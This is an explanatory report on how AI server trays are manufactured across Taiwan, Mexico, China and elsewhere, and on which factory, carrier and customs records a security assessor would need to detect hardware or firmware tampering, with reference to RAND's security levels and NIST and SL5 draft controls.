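# Offshore AI server manufacturing and a security assessor's access to evidence of tampering

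## What an assessor has to find out, and why the evidence lies abroad

AI developers train and run their models on servers that other companies build. Taiwanese manufacturers assemble most of these servers, in Taiwan, Mexico and several other countries, using parts from still more countries, including China. A developer that claims to keep its models secure may have to let an assessor check the claim. The assessor is an outside security tester hired by the developer or appointed by a customer or public authority.

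An assessor can inspect the developer's data center, open a server, read its access logs and copy its firmware, which is the software stored in hardware components that runs before or beneath the operating system. But someone could have altered the server months earlier, on a factory line or in a freight warehouse in another country. The records that would show this belong mostly to factories, carriers and governments abroad, few of which are obliged to answer the assessor's questions.

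Such an alteration could give an attacker access to a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its abilities) or let them sabotage a training run. Software defenses offer limited help because they run on the hardware that may have been altered.

### The companies and the machines

Suppose an AI developer needs 10,000 compute trays, the removable units of an AI server rack that hold the processors and their circuit boards. In a typical arrangement, the developer rents the trays from a hyperscaler, a very large cloud company that buys servers in bulk. The hyperscaler orders them from an original design manufacturer (ODM), a company such as Foxconn, Quanta or Wistron that designs and builds servers for other companies to use or sell under their own names.

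The most valuable parts in each tray are the accelerators, chips that do the heavy arithmetic of AI. A company such as Nvidia designs them and pays another company to fabricate them. The ODM buys the other parts, such as bare circuit boards, memory, power converters and connectors, from its own suppliers. Those companies have suppliers of their own, called sub-tier suppliers, which have no contract with the server's buyer. Carriers move parts and trays between these sites. In the last stage, rack integration, workers fit trays, switches, power and cooling into a rack and test them together, sometimes in a different country from the tray factory.

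Five contracts separate the assessor from a sub-tier supplier of materials. The assessor has a contract with the developer, the developer with the hyperscaler, the hyperscaler with the ODM, the ODM with a board maker, and the board maker with the supplier. If the developer buys its own servers, there are four.

Small parts deserve as much suspicion as the accelerators. Each server board carries a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer that works independently of the main processor and lets administrators restart the server, install firmware and read temperatures remotely. Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), count attacks on firmware among the most significant threats to an AI data center, because firmware runs with high privileges and remains in place when the operating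 system is reinstalled or the disk is replaced. BMCs also share a management network, so a compromise there can spread across a whole cluster, according to *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a gap analysis by the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank.

### What tampering leaves behind

The moment at which an attacker acts largely decides who ends up holding the traces.

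If an attacker alters the board's design before production starts, every board carries the change, so comparing one delivered tray with another does not reveal it. The evidence is a mismatch between the design that the chip designer or ODM approved and the files that the board maker used. Revision histories would show the mismatch, and they are stored on those companies' engineering servers.

During production, someone can substitute a look-alike for the specified part. Purchase orders, lot numbers and incoming inspection results may then conflict, but these records are all at the factory or its suppliers. The part may also differ from the specified one in its markings, internal structure or electrical behavior, which an assessor could detect on a delivered tray. However, dealers also sell counterfeits purely for profit, and in laboratory tests these can look much like parts planted for espionage.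 Telling them apart usually requires the purchasing records.

A hardware implant is a component or circuit change that someone secretly adds to gain access or control. An added component takes up space on the board and isn't listed in the bill of materials, the official parts list. The factory's quality-control images may show it, if the factory keeps them. Comparing a delivered board with a clean one may also reveal it. But an attacker doesn't need to alter the whole order, and if only 20 trays out of 10,000 contain implants, an assessor who opens other trays will miss them.

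Unlike other kinds of tampering, altered firmware leaves its main trace in the machine itself. An assessor can read the stored code in the data center and compare it with the manufacturer's release. Manufacturers also sign their firmware cryptographically, and a changed copy should fail the signature check. However, a valid signature proves only that someone with the key approved the code. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organization RAND, describes hundreds of malicious programs that used signing keys stolen from Microsoft. If an attacker has compromised the key or the engineers who prepare the release, the useful evidence is at the manufacturer, in its build and signing records.

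Interdiction means intercepting equipment in transit, altering it and sending it on. The factory's records will not show the tampering, because it happened after the equipment left. But there may be a broken or replaced seal, a change in a package's weight, or an unexplained gap between two scans of the same pallet. Records of seals, weights and scans, together with warehouse and customs entries, make up the chain of custody, the record of who held an item, where and when, from manufacture to installation. Carriers, warehouse operators and customs authorities each hold part of it.

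Few cases are well documented in public. RAND lists an allegation that Chinese attacks on computer hardware gave access to the servers of large US companies and government suppliers. The same list includes a better-established case, that of Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines. The CIA and German intelligence secretly bought the company, which let them read secret traffic from dozens of countries over decades. An assessor who had asked Crypto AG for its production records would have been relying on documents from a company the attackers owned. RAND also cites press reports from 2013 that US agencies planned to place millions of physical and digital implants.

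Experts RAND interviewed disagreed widely on how feasible supply-chain attacks are. Many of those with national security backgrounds said that the great majority of top-tier state operations they knew of had never become public. The scarcity of known cases is therefore weak reassurance, but it doesn't confirm any allegation of tampering either.

### What current guidance demands

RAND's 2024 report is also the origin of the five security levels for AI systems, SL1 to SL5. Each level corresponds to the attackers that a system should be able to stop:

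- SL1: amateurs.
- SL2: professionals making opportunistic attempts.
- SL3: crime syndicates and insiders.
- SL4: the standard operations of leading cyber-capable institutions.
- SL5: the handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority.

Hardware requirements become stricter at higher security levels. At SL2 a developer reviews the security of its vendors, at SL3 it adopts "security-minded hardware sourcing", and at SL5 it develops hardware itself or buys from an extremely reliable source. An order that passes through an original design manufacturer (ODM) and many small sub-tier suppliers does not easily meet the SL5 requirement. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5.

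Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) wrote *SL5 Standard for AI Security* to turn the top security level, SL5, into requirements. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that wants AI developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Version 0.1 is a preliminary, non-binding draft from March 2026. They assume an attacker with up to $1 billion, years of time, and the equivalent of 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of the public state of the art.

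The draft is an overlay, a set of additions and changes to SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security controls. It contains nine supply-chain controls. For six of them, Thiergart and colleagues mostly refer the reader to SP 800-161, NIST's general guide to supply-chain risk. They wrote new guidance for the other three, all of which concern accelerators. BMCs, power boards and network cards therefore get little beyond the general guidance.

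The table lists the supply-chain controls (SR) that matter most to an assessor, and two acquisition controls (SA). The last column is an inference from the controls' wording, since Thiergart and colleagues do not sort them by the access each one requires.

| Control | Duty | What an assessor needs in order to check it |
|---|---|---|
| SR-13, supplier inventory | List suppliers, their products and their risk levels | The developer's files; names below the ODM have to come from the ODM |
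| SR-3(3), flow-down | Make main contractors repeat the security terms in their subcontracts | Contracts in the hands of the ODM and its suppliers |
| SR-6, supplier review | Assess all suppliers continuously against the same criteria | Supplier documents, and a factory visit to confirm them |
| SA-11, testing by the maker | Have the maker check for counterfeits, verify where parts came from and produce the results | Factory test records |
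| SA-21, screening | Screen people with access to hardware development or critical parts | Personnel records at the supplier |
| SR-9(1), protection during production | Have chip providers guard against tampering in design, manufacture and integration | Access to the chip designer and the fabrication plant |
| SR-5(2), sample testing | Test a sample of accelerators before accepting them | Delivered units |
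| SR-10, inspection | Examine critical parts by X-ray, material analysis and electrical tests | Delivered units, and a trustworthy unit or design to compare them with |

Only the last two rows describe work that an assessor could do at the data center or a nearby laboratory. For SR-5(2), Thiergart and colleagues specify checking that the host computer cannot read the sampled accelerator's protected memory, that the accelerator produces valid attestation (a cryptographically signed report on its identity and the firmware it started with), and that it refuses firmware without a proper signature.

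These are sensible tests of whether security features work, but they are much weaker as a search for tampering, because an accelerator could pass all three while an implant sat elsewhere on the same board. SR-10 is better suited to finding such an implant, at least in principle. Thiergart and colleagues call for inspection before first use and periodically afterwards, but they don't specify which components are critical or how often to repeat the inspection. They give no sample size for either control.

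Even the tests on delivered machines depend on a factory. An accelerator proves its identity with a key that the manufacturer embeds during production, and it checks firmware against another key from the same source. If someone interfered at that point, a compromised machine could still pass the tests. Thiergart and colleagues warn in their guidance on SR-9(1) that an attacker who modifies a chip during manufacturing can bypass all other security mechanisms. To check for such a modification, an assessor would need access to the plant or very good evidence from it.

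The controls that reach upstream suppliers rely on documents and contracts. A flow-down clause requires a supplier to impose the same duties on its own suppliers, and Thiergart and colleagues want due diligence to extend to fourth- and fifth-party suppliers. How far up the supply chain such clauses reach in practice depends on bargaining power. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that few vendors make the key AI hardware, which leaves buyers with less leverage in procurement. In the hypothetical order, the developer has even less leverage because it rents the trays and never negotiates with the ODM.

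Supplier review under SR-6 could likewise be done without a site visit. An independent party may carry it out, which would suit an assessor, but the materials NIST lists for the review are written processes and controls, intelligence and public information, not visits. The inventory under SR-13 has a similar weakness. NIST's control text sets the minimum at first-tier suppliers, and for a developer that rents its servers, the hyperscaler may be the only one. Thiergart and colleagues ask for an inventory of all suppliers, which is more useful but much harder to produce.

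Under a further control, SR-11, developers buy from lists of qualified bidders and manufacturers. According to CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, vetted sources limit a buyer's exposure to risk. Such a list records a judgment about a company, so it can't show what happened to a particular tray. Thiergart and colleagues also mention the Trusted Foundry program, a US government scheme for trusted chip supply, but private companies can use it only when contracting for the government.

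The draft has no entry for provenance, the documented history of where a part came from and who handled it. That history is close to what an assessor needs to investigate tampering. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, which uses the same control family, lists provenance as SR-04. The omission may mean little, because Thiergart and colleagues say that SL5 also requires most controls from existing high-security baselines, and they confined this version to measures that take years to prepare. Still, a buyer has to negotiate the right to see provenance records before it places an order.

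### Factory access as an unasked question

Thiergart and colleagues list what they do not know, but they do not mention factory access. Their three main open questions concern vetting staff, detecting malicious data and securing network links between sites. An appendix adds more, including two under supply-chain security, but both of those concern data: how to test systems that detect adversarial content, and how to track processing when a developer adds a new type of data. They come closest to the issue of factory access when they question whether a developer's private certification of its own secure buildings gives meaningful assurance. The same doubt could apply to an ODM's certification of its own factory, but they do not raise it.

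NIST's draft, published as SP 800-239 in July 2026, has the same gap. Guo and Tomlinson write that manufacturers around the world supply the components, and that attackers, including states, target servers, accelerators and networking gear to install backdoors, steal intellectual property or prepare sabotage. They say demand for AI hardware has created a "high-volume, concentrated, and poorly secured supply chain". Yet they confine their analysis to the computing environment and leave the supply chain to a companion effort, along with buildings, power and cooling systems, and personnel.

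The remedies they do propose work inside the data center. One is a hardware root of trust, a fixed component that verifies software before it runs. It is useful against altered firmware, but it is itself a manufactured part, so the assessor still has to check the factory that made it.

NIST took comments on the draft from Guo and Tomlinson until September 25, 2026, and no final version appears to have followed by early December. The law firm Wiley notes in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) that NIST's security publications have been turning into regulatory expectations for more than a decade. If this one does so before its companion appears, a developer could meet the expectation without asking where its trays had been. NIST does touch on hardware sourcing elsewhere, in recommendations for the semiconductor industry released on September 1 (NIST, 2026), which include verifiable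 components and procurement requirements.

An assessor with 10,000 trays to check currently has a list of things to verify but no agreed way to get access to most of the sites where the evidence would be. The assessor has to work site by site, from the plant that made the bare boards to the warehouse where the finished racks awaited shipment, and establish who holds evidence of what happened at each one and whether it can be obtained.

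## Tracing an AI server back to its factories

Before asking anyone for evidence, the assessor needs to list the sites where someone could have altered a tray and the companies that run them. Nobody publishes such a list for a given order, so the assessor has to work backwards from the delivered machine.

The assessor can use the serial numbers and shipping labels in the data center to find the address that the racks came from. The hyperscaler should know which of the ODM's plants integrated those racks and which assembled the trays. The ODM knows where it mounted chips on the circuit boards and which companies sold it the bare boards and other parts, and those companies know their own suppliers. At every step the assessor should ask for a street address as well as a company name, because a company such as Foxconn has plants in several countries, and the address determines whose law applies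 and who could have got into the building.

Each entry also needs a note of whether the origin is documented or inferred. An origin is documented if a company involved has stated it, for example in a shipping paper or a published report. It is inferred if the assessor deduced it from the trade press or from the company's usual practice.

Nvidia reported in its sustainability report for fiscal year 2025 that one of its liquid-cooled racks has 600,000 components, which is too many to trace. An assessor can reasonably start with the parts that run their own code or control other parts (the accelerators, the BMC, the chips that store firmware, the network cards and the power converters) and leave screws and brackets for later.

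### The trade's assembly levels

An ODM may answer the question "where did you build this?" with a number. Manufacturers divide server production into twelve levels, L1 to L12, and speak of an "L6 site" or an "L10 site". A US server maker sets out the whole scale in AMAX's *Server Manufacturing Levels Defined*:

- L1 and L2: single parts and small subassemblies.
- L3 to L5: the chassis (the server's case), then the power supply and cables, then a complete enclosure with tested connections.
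- L6: the motherboard goes into the chassis, and workers switch the machine on to test it.
- L7 to L9: add-on cards such as accelerators, then drives, then the main processor and memory.
- L10: a complete, tested server with its software.
- L11: servers, switches and cables in a rack, tested together.
- L12: several racks joined and tested as one system.

On this scale a finished compute tray is roughly an L10 product, and rack integration is L11.

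*Server Manufacturing Levels*, from the Taiwanese manufacturer GIGABYTE, defines L6, L10, L11 and L12 in much the same way, but says the exact scope depends on the manufacturer and the project. For example, Equus, a systems integrator, uses L9 for installing network cards, while AMAX uses it for installing the processor and memory. For Exxact, which also builds servers to order, L12 means logistics and deployment. A supplier that says it did "L12 in Texas" may therefore have built and tested a cluster there or only delivered one. The assessor should ask for a description of the work along with the level number.

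The levels also help show where firmware was installed or changed. According to GIGABYTE, workers may set up the BMC and other firmware at L10, and may make firmware versions match across the whole rack at L11. If those stages took place in different countries, people at two sites had the opportunity to write code to the same tray.

AMAX's version of this scale follows the server's case from bare metal onwards, and the motherboard first appears at L6, already finished. No level covers making the bare board or mounting chips on it. An assessor who asks only for the L6, L10 and L11 sites could therefore miss the factory where someone had the best chance to add a component to the board.

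### Where manufacturers do the work

Board work tends to stay in Asia, while final assembly moves closer to the customer. According to *Supply Chain Topology*, published by the ODM Wiwynn, the company mounts components on boards and builds chassis (L5 and L6) in Tainan, Taiwan, and Johor Bahru, Malaysia. It assembles servers and racks (L10 and L11) in Mexico, Czechia and Johor Bahru. Some key components go directly from their makers to the later stages, so an accelerator in a Mexican-built tray may never have passed through the Taiwanese board plant.

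DIGITIMES's *Global Server Supply Chain Status and Analysis* describes a similar route for Taiwanese manufacturers in Mexico generally, in which they bring in materials from the Asia-Pacific region, assemble servers in Mexico and deliver them to the United States. Kelly's article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, *Taiwan firms key to nearshoring and reshoring to support AI boom*, places Inventec, Pegatron and Wiwynn in Ciudad Juárez, Foxconn in Chihuahua state and Guadalajara, and Quanta in Monterrey.

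Published accounts of this kind sometimes conflict. DIGITIMES's *Mexico temporarily becomes a safe haven for Taiwanese EMS providers*, written after the US tariff announcement of April 2025, describes Quanta as the only one of Taiwan's four large server makers without a factory in Mexico. Quanta may have set one up soon afterward, or one of the accounts may be wrong. An assessor whose trays came from Quanta should check with Quanta or the hyperscaler.

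A correct list of the sites behind last year's order may be wrong for this year's, even with the same ODM and the same model of server. A contributor who has visited the Mexican plants writes in El Financiero's *Lo que no sabías sobre la industria de ensamblaje de servidores* (2026) that the same Taiwanese companies also have investments in Malaysia, Thailand, the Philippines, Poland and the Czech Republic. Lee's *Server ODMs race to expand globally as parts shortages bite* (July 2026) reported expansion projects from California and Texas to Vietnam.

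Taiwanese companies dominate server manufacturing, though estimates of their share differ. DIGITIMES put six of them (Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron, Wiwynn, Inventec and Mitac) at 79.2% of world server shipments in the fourth quarter of 2023, and expected 82.6% by the first quarter of 2025. JETRO (2025), Japan's trade promotion agency, cites an estimate by the research institute MIC that all Taiwanese companies together account for 85.9% of servers and 96.8% of AI servers in 2025, counting core parts such as motherboards. Wiwynn's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) puts the Taiwanese share of servers at "more than 90%".

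These are shares held by Taiwanese companies, wherever their factories are, but they show that a handful of firms will hold most of the assembly evidence. *Foxconn targets 50% control of global AI server market* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Foxconn, the largest of these firms, wants to grow further and that its manufacturing is fully booked through 2028. Foxconn therefore has little commercial reason to do a customer's assessor a favor.

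Mexico supplied nearly 40% of US server imports in the second quarter of 2026, more than any other country, according to figures from the bank Banamex reported in Mexico News Daily's *Mexico moves past Taiwan as the top AI server exporter*. Over the first half of the year, its share was 34.5%, just behind Taiwan's 36%.

### Why the country of origin is not enough

Customs authorities generally assign a finished product a single country of origin. The legal tests vary, but they commonly depend on where the product last changed substantially, or on whether its foreign parts were processed enough. A rack with Taiwanese boards, Korean memory and Chinese connectors may thus enter the United States as a Mexican product. Even a correct declaration can be of little use in finding the factory that made the boards.

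Trade statistics suggest that much of the work on servers exported from Mexico is done before they arrive there. According to S&P Global Market Intelligence's *Picture This* (2026), Mexico imported $28.4 billion of computer servers from Taiwan in the first half of 2026, compared with $15.1 billion in all of 2025. It exported $82.9 billion of servers in the same half-year, so the imports equaled about a third of the exports by value. Some of the imported machines may have stayed in Mexico, but many of the exported ones were probably already classified as servers when they arrived from Taiwan.

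Other Mexican figures suggest that factories there assemble servers from imported parts. Torres (2026) reports in *Del chip al data center* that analysts at Banco Base found a correlation of 0.97 between Mexico's imports of key components and its exports of processing units. The two rise and fall almost together, as expected if factories import parts, assemble them and ship them out. López-Portillo (2026) puts the Mexican content of the servers at 7% in *México ensambla el futuro de otros*. Neither figure shows which countries supplied the imported parts.

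The customs codes are broad as well. Kelly explains that code 8471, under which Mexico exported more than $85 billion of goods in 2025, covers laptops and motherboards as well as servers, so an entry could be a rack or a single board. Export totals also differ by source. Banamex puts Mexico's server exports to US AI data centers at $60.4 billion in the first half of 2026, well below S&P's $82.9 billion for exports to all countries. The difference in destination explains only part of the gap, since S&P finds that 93.9% of Mexico's server exports go to the United States.

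Import statistics could mislead readers most about China, because a server is recorded as an import from the country where it was assembled, wherever its components were made. By Banamex's figures, China's share of US purchases of computer equipment fell from 60.4% in 2017 to 2% in the first half of 2026. But *Taiwan AI server supply chain expands China footprint* (Lee, 2026) found in August 2026 that Taiwan's AI server suppliers were increasing their investment in China, mostly in components and much less in full-system assembly. Components made there can reach the United States inside a server assembled in Mexico or Taiwan.

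In September, Lee (2026) reported in *US-Mexico trade talks put AI servers in focus* that the US government was pressing Mexico for tighter rules of origin to limit the use of parts from outside North America, particularly from China.

### The parts of a current Nvidia rack

The Vera Rubin NVL72 is Nvidia's current rack-scale AI system. On May 31, 2026, Nvidia (2026) announced that the Vera Rubin platform, which includes this rack and four other rack types, was ramping up to full production, with shipments to start in the fall. Nvidia counted more than 350 factories in 30 countries and 150 partners in Taiwan alone. It named the companies that build the systems but did not list the factories.

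Nvidia is more specific about who makes its most valuable parts. In its sustainability report for fiscal year 2026, it names the companies that fabricate its chips, supply its memory and assemble its products. It names no maker of circuit boards, BMC chips, firmware storage, power supplies or cooling parts in that passage.

For these, the assessor has to rely on weaker sources. SemiAnalysis' *VR NVL72 Component BoM and Power Budget Model* is a bill of materials that the research firm sells to investors and others. It covers the main part groups in the rack, including network cards, circuit boards and cooling parts. stock-llm-wiki's *VR200 Vera Rubin NVL72 機櫃 BOM 全拆解與 ODM 供應鏈格局* (2026), a machine-generated summary of SemiAnalysis' research, names some suppliers of power parts. IntuitionLabs, a vendor's blog, names suppliers for the older GB200 generation, but wrongly describes the Japanese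 company Ibiden as Taiwanese. An assessor can use these sources to decide whom to ask, but shouldn't base a finding on them.

| Part | Likely maker and country | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Processors | TSMC (Taiwan) or Samsung (South Korea) | Makers documented for Nvidia's chips in general; plant inferred |
| Chip packaging | TSMC, Amkor or SPIL, in Taiwan or elsewhere | Companies documented as Nvidia partners; their role in this rack inferred |
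| Memory | SK Hynix, Samsung (both South Korea) or Micron (US) | Makers documented; plants unknown |
| Substrates, the small boards beneath the chips | Unimicron, Nan Ya PCB (both Taiwan) or Ibiden (Japan) | Inferred from the previous generation |
| Main circuit boards | Unknown | Ask the ODM |
| BMC chip | Perhaps Aspeed (Taiwan) | Inferred only from Aspeed's leading position in BMC chips |
| Firmware storage | Unknown | Ask the ODM |
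| Network cards | Designed by Nvidia; assembly site unknown | Designer documented |
| Power converters | Delta (Taiwan), Silergy or Joulwatt (both with roots in China) | Inferred from a weak source |
| Rack power supplies and cooling | Unknown | Ask the ODM |
| Final assembly | Foxconn, Wistron or Fabrinet | Companies documented for Nvidia's products in general; plant unknown |

The companies' home countries are only a starting point for tracing the factories. Micron is American, but a particular Micron memory chip may have been made in another country, and a Chinese chip designer may have its chips fabricated in Taiwan.

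Most of the documented entries are for the expensive chips. The BMC and its firmware storage matter just as much to an attacker, but their origins are among the hardest to establish from public sources. The hyperscaler may be the best place to ask, because large cloud companies mostly design the management module themselves, according to stock-llm-wiki. In a report on Nvidia's plans for this generation, Tom's Hardware likewise described server makers adding their own BMC and management software.

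The same unconfirmed report described Nvidia supplying complete L10 trays to the companies that build the racks, with Foxconn and possibly Quanta and Wistron making the trays under direct contract with Nvidia. If a hyperscaler's trays arrive this way, the ODM that integrated its racks may know little about how another company made the trays. The assessor would then have to approach Nvidia or its contractor, through a different set of contracts.

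The design can also change late. In March 2026, Wang reported in *Vera Rubin compute tray design unfinalized as Nvidia pushes supply diversification* that the tray's design was not yet final, with mass production due in the third quarter. More suppliers would make Nvidia less vulnerable to a shortage, but two trays of the same model could then have different manufacturing histories.

### A hypothetical order of 10,000 trays

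In this hypothetical case, the order of 10,000 compute trays follows a route similar to the ones that Wiwynn and DIGITIMES describe. The developer still rents from a hyperscaler, whose ODM assembled the trays and integrated the racks in Ciudad Juárez, Mexico. The circuit boards came from Taiwan, and some power converters and connectors came from China.

| Site | Place | Work | Who can identify the site |
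|---|---|---|---|
| Data center | Texas | Installation and use | Developer |
| Carriers and border warehouse | Ciudad Juárez and El Paso | Moving and storing finished racks | Hyperscaler |
| ODM's integration plant | Ciudad Juárez | Tray assembly (L10) and rack integration (L11) | Hyperscaler |
| Airports and freight warehouses | Taiwan and Mexico | Moving boards to Mexico | ODM |
| ODM's board plant | Tainan | Mounting chips on boards (part of L6) | ODM |
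| Bare-board maker | Taiwan | Making the empty circuit boards | ODM |
| Makers of power converters and connectors | China | Making parts for the boards and trays | ODM for the company, the maker for the plant |
| Makers of accelerators and memory | Taiwan and South Korea | Fabrication and packaging | Nvidia and the memory makers |
| Makers and sellers of BMC and firmware-storage chips | Unknown | Making, selling and perhaps programming the chips | ODM or hyperscaler |
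| Suppliers of board materials | Unknown, some probably in China | Making laminate, copper foil and other materials | Bare-board maker |

With only the developer's help, the assessor can identify the data center with certainty and perhaps the address on a shipping label. The hyperscaler can also identify the integration plant and the carriers that brought the racks north. Tracing the servers back before Ciudad Juárez depends largely on the ODM, and the assessor can usually get no further. The ODM has no contract with the developer and may regard its suppliers' names as a commercial secret.

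Beyond that point, Nvidia's public statements name some of the companies involved but not their plants. For the Chinese parts, the assessor may learn from the ODM which company made the connectors but not which of its factories made them. The suppliers of board materials are one contract further away, and the assessor can't identify them unless the bare-board maker cooperates.

One list may not cover all 10,000 trays, either. A hyperscaler buys in bulk and may not decide which trays will serve which developer until they arrive, so the developer's share could come from several production runs, or from plants in two countries. The assessor should therefore tie each site to a range of serial numbers. Otherwise, the assessor might rely on a true answer about the Tainan plant that applies to only 7,000 of the trays.

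### Sources for the map and their gaps

The most useful single document is the tray's bill of materials. It usually identifies each part and often its manufacturer, but it describes the product as the engineers specified it and normally doesn't name the factory that made a part or the dealer that sold it. If the ODM refuses to share its bill of materials, a purchased version such as SemiAnalysis' can help an assessor frame questions. According to SemiAnalysis, vendors' shares of the subcomponents will decide who gains from the Rubin buildout. But an assessor who knows that one company sells 60% of a part and another sells 40% still can't tell which of them supplied the part in a particular tray.

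An approved-vendor list shows every manufacturer the ODM may use for each part, so the assessor knows to ask about all of them. A voltage regulator, for example, might have three approved makers, one of them in China. But the list doesn't show which ones the ODM bought from for this order.

Import records sometimes connect a named shipper with a named recipient on a particular date, but their coverage is poor for the shipments that matter most to this order. Commercial databases of US imports rely mainly on ship manifests, so they don't normally include boards that fly from Taiwan to Mexico or racks that cross the border from Ciudad Juárez by truck. Where a record exists, it may give only a general product description and the address of a head office or freight agent.

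In a teardown, someone takes a delivered tray apart and identifies the components from their markings and structure. The evidence comes from the machine itself, so the assessor needs only the owner's permission. However, many small parts carry no useful markings, and a counterfeiter will copy the markings of the genuine part. A teardown also covers only the tray that was taken apart. It works best alongside the bill of materials and the approved-vendor list. If the tray contains a different regulator from the one in the bill of materials, the approved-vendor list may show that the change was permitted. If the regulator's maker isn't on that list, the assessor can ask the ODM why the part was used.

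Company filings are public and carry legal weight, but companies write them for investors. In its annual report, Wiwynn attributes 33.3% of its 2025 purchases to an unnamed "Supplier F", up from 12.4% the year before. It names its parent, Wistron, as the source of another 8.1%. It gives the source of its processors only as "USA", although a US chip company may have its processors fabricated in Asia. Wiwynn also says that customers designated Supplier F and another large supplier, so the hyperscaler may already know names that the ODM keeps out of its filings.

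Nvidia's accounts have a similar limitation because they track sales, which may not match the physical route the chips took. Nvidia's *Segment Information* for fiscal year 2026 classifies revenue by the location of customers' headquarters. The company estimates that 76% of the data-center revenue from customers headquartered in Taiwan was for end customers in the United States and Europe.

An assessor can also buy a map from DIGITIMES with more than 400 data points on factories and more than 500 on suppliers. The basic report has a list price of $5,000, which is cheap compared with an AI cluster. The map could reveal a plant that the ODM didn't mention, but it shows only where companies operate and can't be used to link a serial number to a plant.

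All of these sources give little information about brokers, who buy parts and resell them. Suppose the ODM runs out of a flash chip and buys 2,000 from a broker. The bill of materials still lists the right manufacturer, and the chips may be genuine. But they have spent time in a warehouse that appears on no approved-vendor list, where someone could have replaced or reprogrammed them. The manufacturer may not know that the broker had them. A teardown would find the expected part number and raise no suspicion.

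An assessor can miss a factory when an ODM substitutes parts in the middle of production. The ODM might build 6,000 trays with one maker's regulator, run short, and finish the other 4,000 with a second maker's. If both parts share an internal stock number, the bill of materials may not change. An assessor who opens only a tray from the first batch will not learn about the second maker and will leave its factory off the list.

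How often this happens with AI servers isn't publicly known, but the conditions for it exist. Lee's July report describes parts shortages amid a flood of orders, and El Financiero's *Demanda de IA dispara a 7 meses tiempos de entrega de servidores* (2026) put delivery times for servers in Mexico at up to seven months in November. The assessor should ask the ODM for every change of part or seller during the order, with the dates and the affected serial numbers. Only the ODM's purchasing and production records can confirm the answer.

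## The records that factories and carriers keep

An assessor who asks an ODM for "production records" may receive a certificate of conformity, in which the manufacturer declares that the goods meet the specification. This does not help establish whether a particular tray was tampered with. The assessor has to ask for specific records by name and know which company holds each one.

### The database behind a serial number

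Most factory records about a tray are in the manufacturing execution system (MES), the software that tracks each unit through the plant. Some manufacturers call it a shop-floor information system, including Advantech, a Taiwanese maker of industrial computers, which lists it under manufacturing traceability.

The MES tracks each circuit board by its serial number, which a machine or worker attaches as a barcode at the start of the line. Each later station scans the barcode, and the MES checks that the board passed the previous step. When the station finishes, it sends the MES the time, the machine, the operator, the program and the result. Later scans link the board's serial number to a tray and the tray's to a rack. The assessor could start with a tray in Texas and follow the links back to the reel of capacitors that a machine in Tainan used for the tray's boards.

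A manufacturing execution system (MES) can cover more than circuit boards. Wiwynn's *Manufacturing & Quality* describes automated lines, all connected to the company's MES, that leak-test, flush and fill liquid-cooling equipment.

How far back the records trace parts depends on what the customer paid for. IPC's *Standard for Manufacturing and Supply Chain Traceability of Electronic Products* (2020), from the electronics industry's main standards body, lists the data to record for nearly every production step and defines four levels of detail. At the highest level, according to SMT007 Magazine's *IPC-1782 Standard for Traceability Supporting Counterfeit Component Detection*, the records leave no doubt about when one supply of parts replaced another during placement. From these, an assessor could tell which 6,000 trays got the first maker's voltage regulator and which 4,000 got the second's.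 With less detail, the assessor might learn only that both makers' parts went into the order.

The 2016 edition of IPC's standard bases the minimum requirements on the risk "as agreed between user and supplier". For these trays the user is the hyperscaler, so the assessor is limited to the level of traceability the hyperscaler chose. I-Connect007, a trade publisher, says people who need traceability data often find that the agreed specification omitted it to save money. IPC has since revised the standard, so the assessor should ask which edition and level the contract specifies.

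ODMs have their own reason to keep good records. Circuits Assembly, a trade magazine, compares traceability data to insurance because the data helps a manufacturer show that a defect was not its fault. The same motive could lead an ODM to find and hand over records that clear it faster than records that don't.

### From incoming parts to a packed tray

The bare-board maker's records come first. They include data on etching and plating, and the artwork files from which it made the boards.

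At the ODM's board plant, receiving staff log the seller, part number, manufacturer's lot number and date code of each delivery, and may test a sample. Accelerators and other expensive parts have their own serial numbers, but capacitors and resistors usually don't, because a reel can hold thousands of identical ones. With the log, an assessor can trace a suspect capacitor to a lot but can't tell it apart from the others in that lot.

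Machines then print solder paste on the board, place the parts and pass the board through an oven. Cameras photograph the result, a step called automated optical inspection, and X-ray machines examine solder joints hidden beneath the larger chips. Some plants may keep every image, while others may keep only the images of failed boards or only the pass or fail results, so the assessor should ask what each plant keeps.

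The factory then runs electrical tests. An in-circuit test uses probes to measure resistance, capacitance and connections at points on the board, and a functional test checks the board while it is running. The measured values are more useful to the assessor than the pass or fail result, because the assessor can look for a board that passed but differs noticeably from the others in its batch.

When a board fails, a technician at a repair bench replaces the faulty part and logs the fault, the replacement and the new test result. The bench is an especially good place for an insider to add an implant, because the technician has tools, time and a legitimate reason to solder. The repair log is therefore worth reading closely, but a technician who tampered with a board may also have written its log entry.

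Next, a station loads firmware into the board's storage chips, unless a distributor programmed them beforehand. The station's log may contain only a version number, which an attacker could leave unchanged while altering the code. A better log includes a hash, a short value calculated from the code, which the assessor can compare with the hash of the official release.

Some components also receive the secret keys and certificates that they later use for attestation. The factory logs which serial number received which certificate, and the issuer keeps its own list. If the issuer signed 10,300 certificates for 10,000 trays, someone has to account for the other 300, which may belong to scrapped boards or to copies that can pass as genuine. IPC's 2020 edition has a table for programming firmware but none specifically for installing keys, so the assessor shouldn't assume that a plant following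 the standard keeps the certificate log in the MES.

At the integration plant, workers run the finished tray under load and save a list of the parts and firmware versions it reports. The assessor can compare this list with a fresh one from the data center. After this test, packers scan the tray or rack, weigh the crate and note the number of any seal.

| Production record | Usual holder | Tampering it could reveal | Who could falsify it |
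|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases and incoming lots | ODM; the seller has matching invoices | Substituted parts, purchases from brokers | Purchasing or receiving staff, the seller |
| Design revisions and machine programs | ODM; the bare-board maker and chip designer have some of the files | A part added to the design | Engineers who can release a design |
| Optical and X-ray images | ODM | A part added or swapped on the board | Inspection engineers, MES administrators |
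| Electrical test results | ODM, or a contractor that operates the test equipment | Extra connections, parts with unusual values | Test engineers, the contractor |
| Repair log | ODM | Unexplained soldering or part changes | The repair technician |
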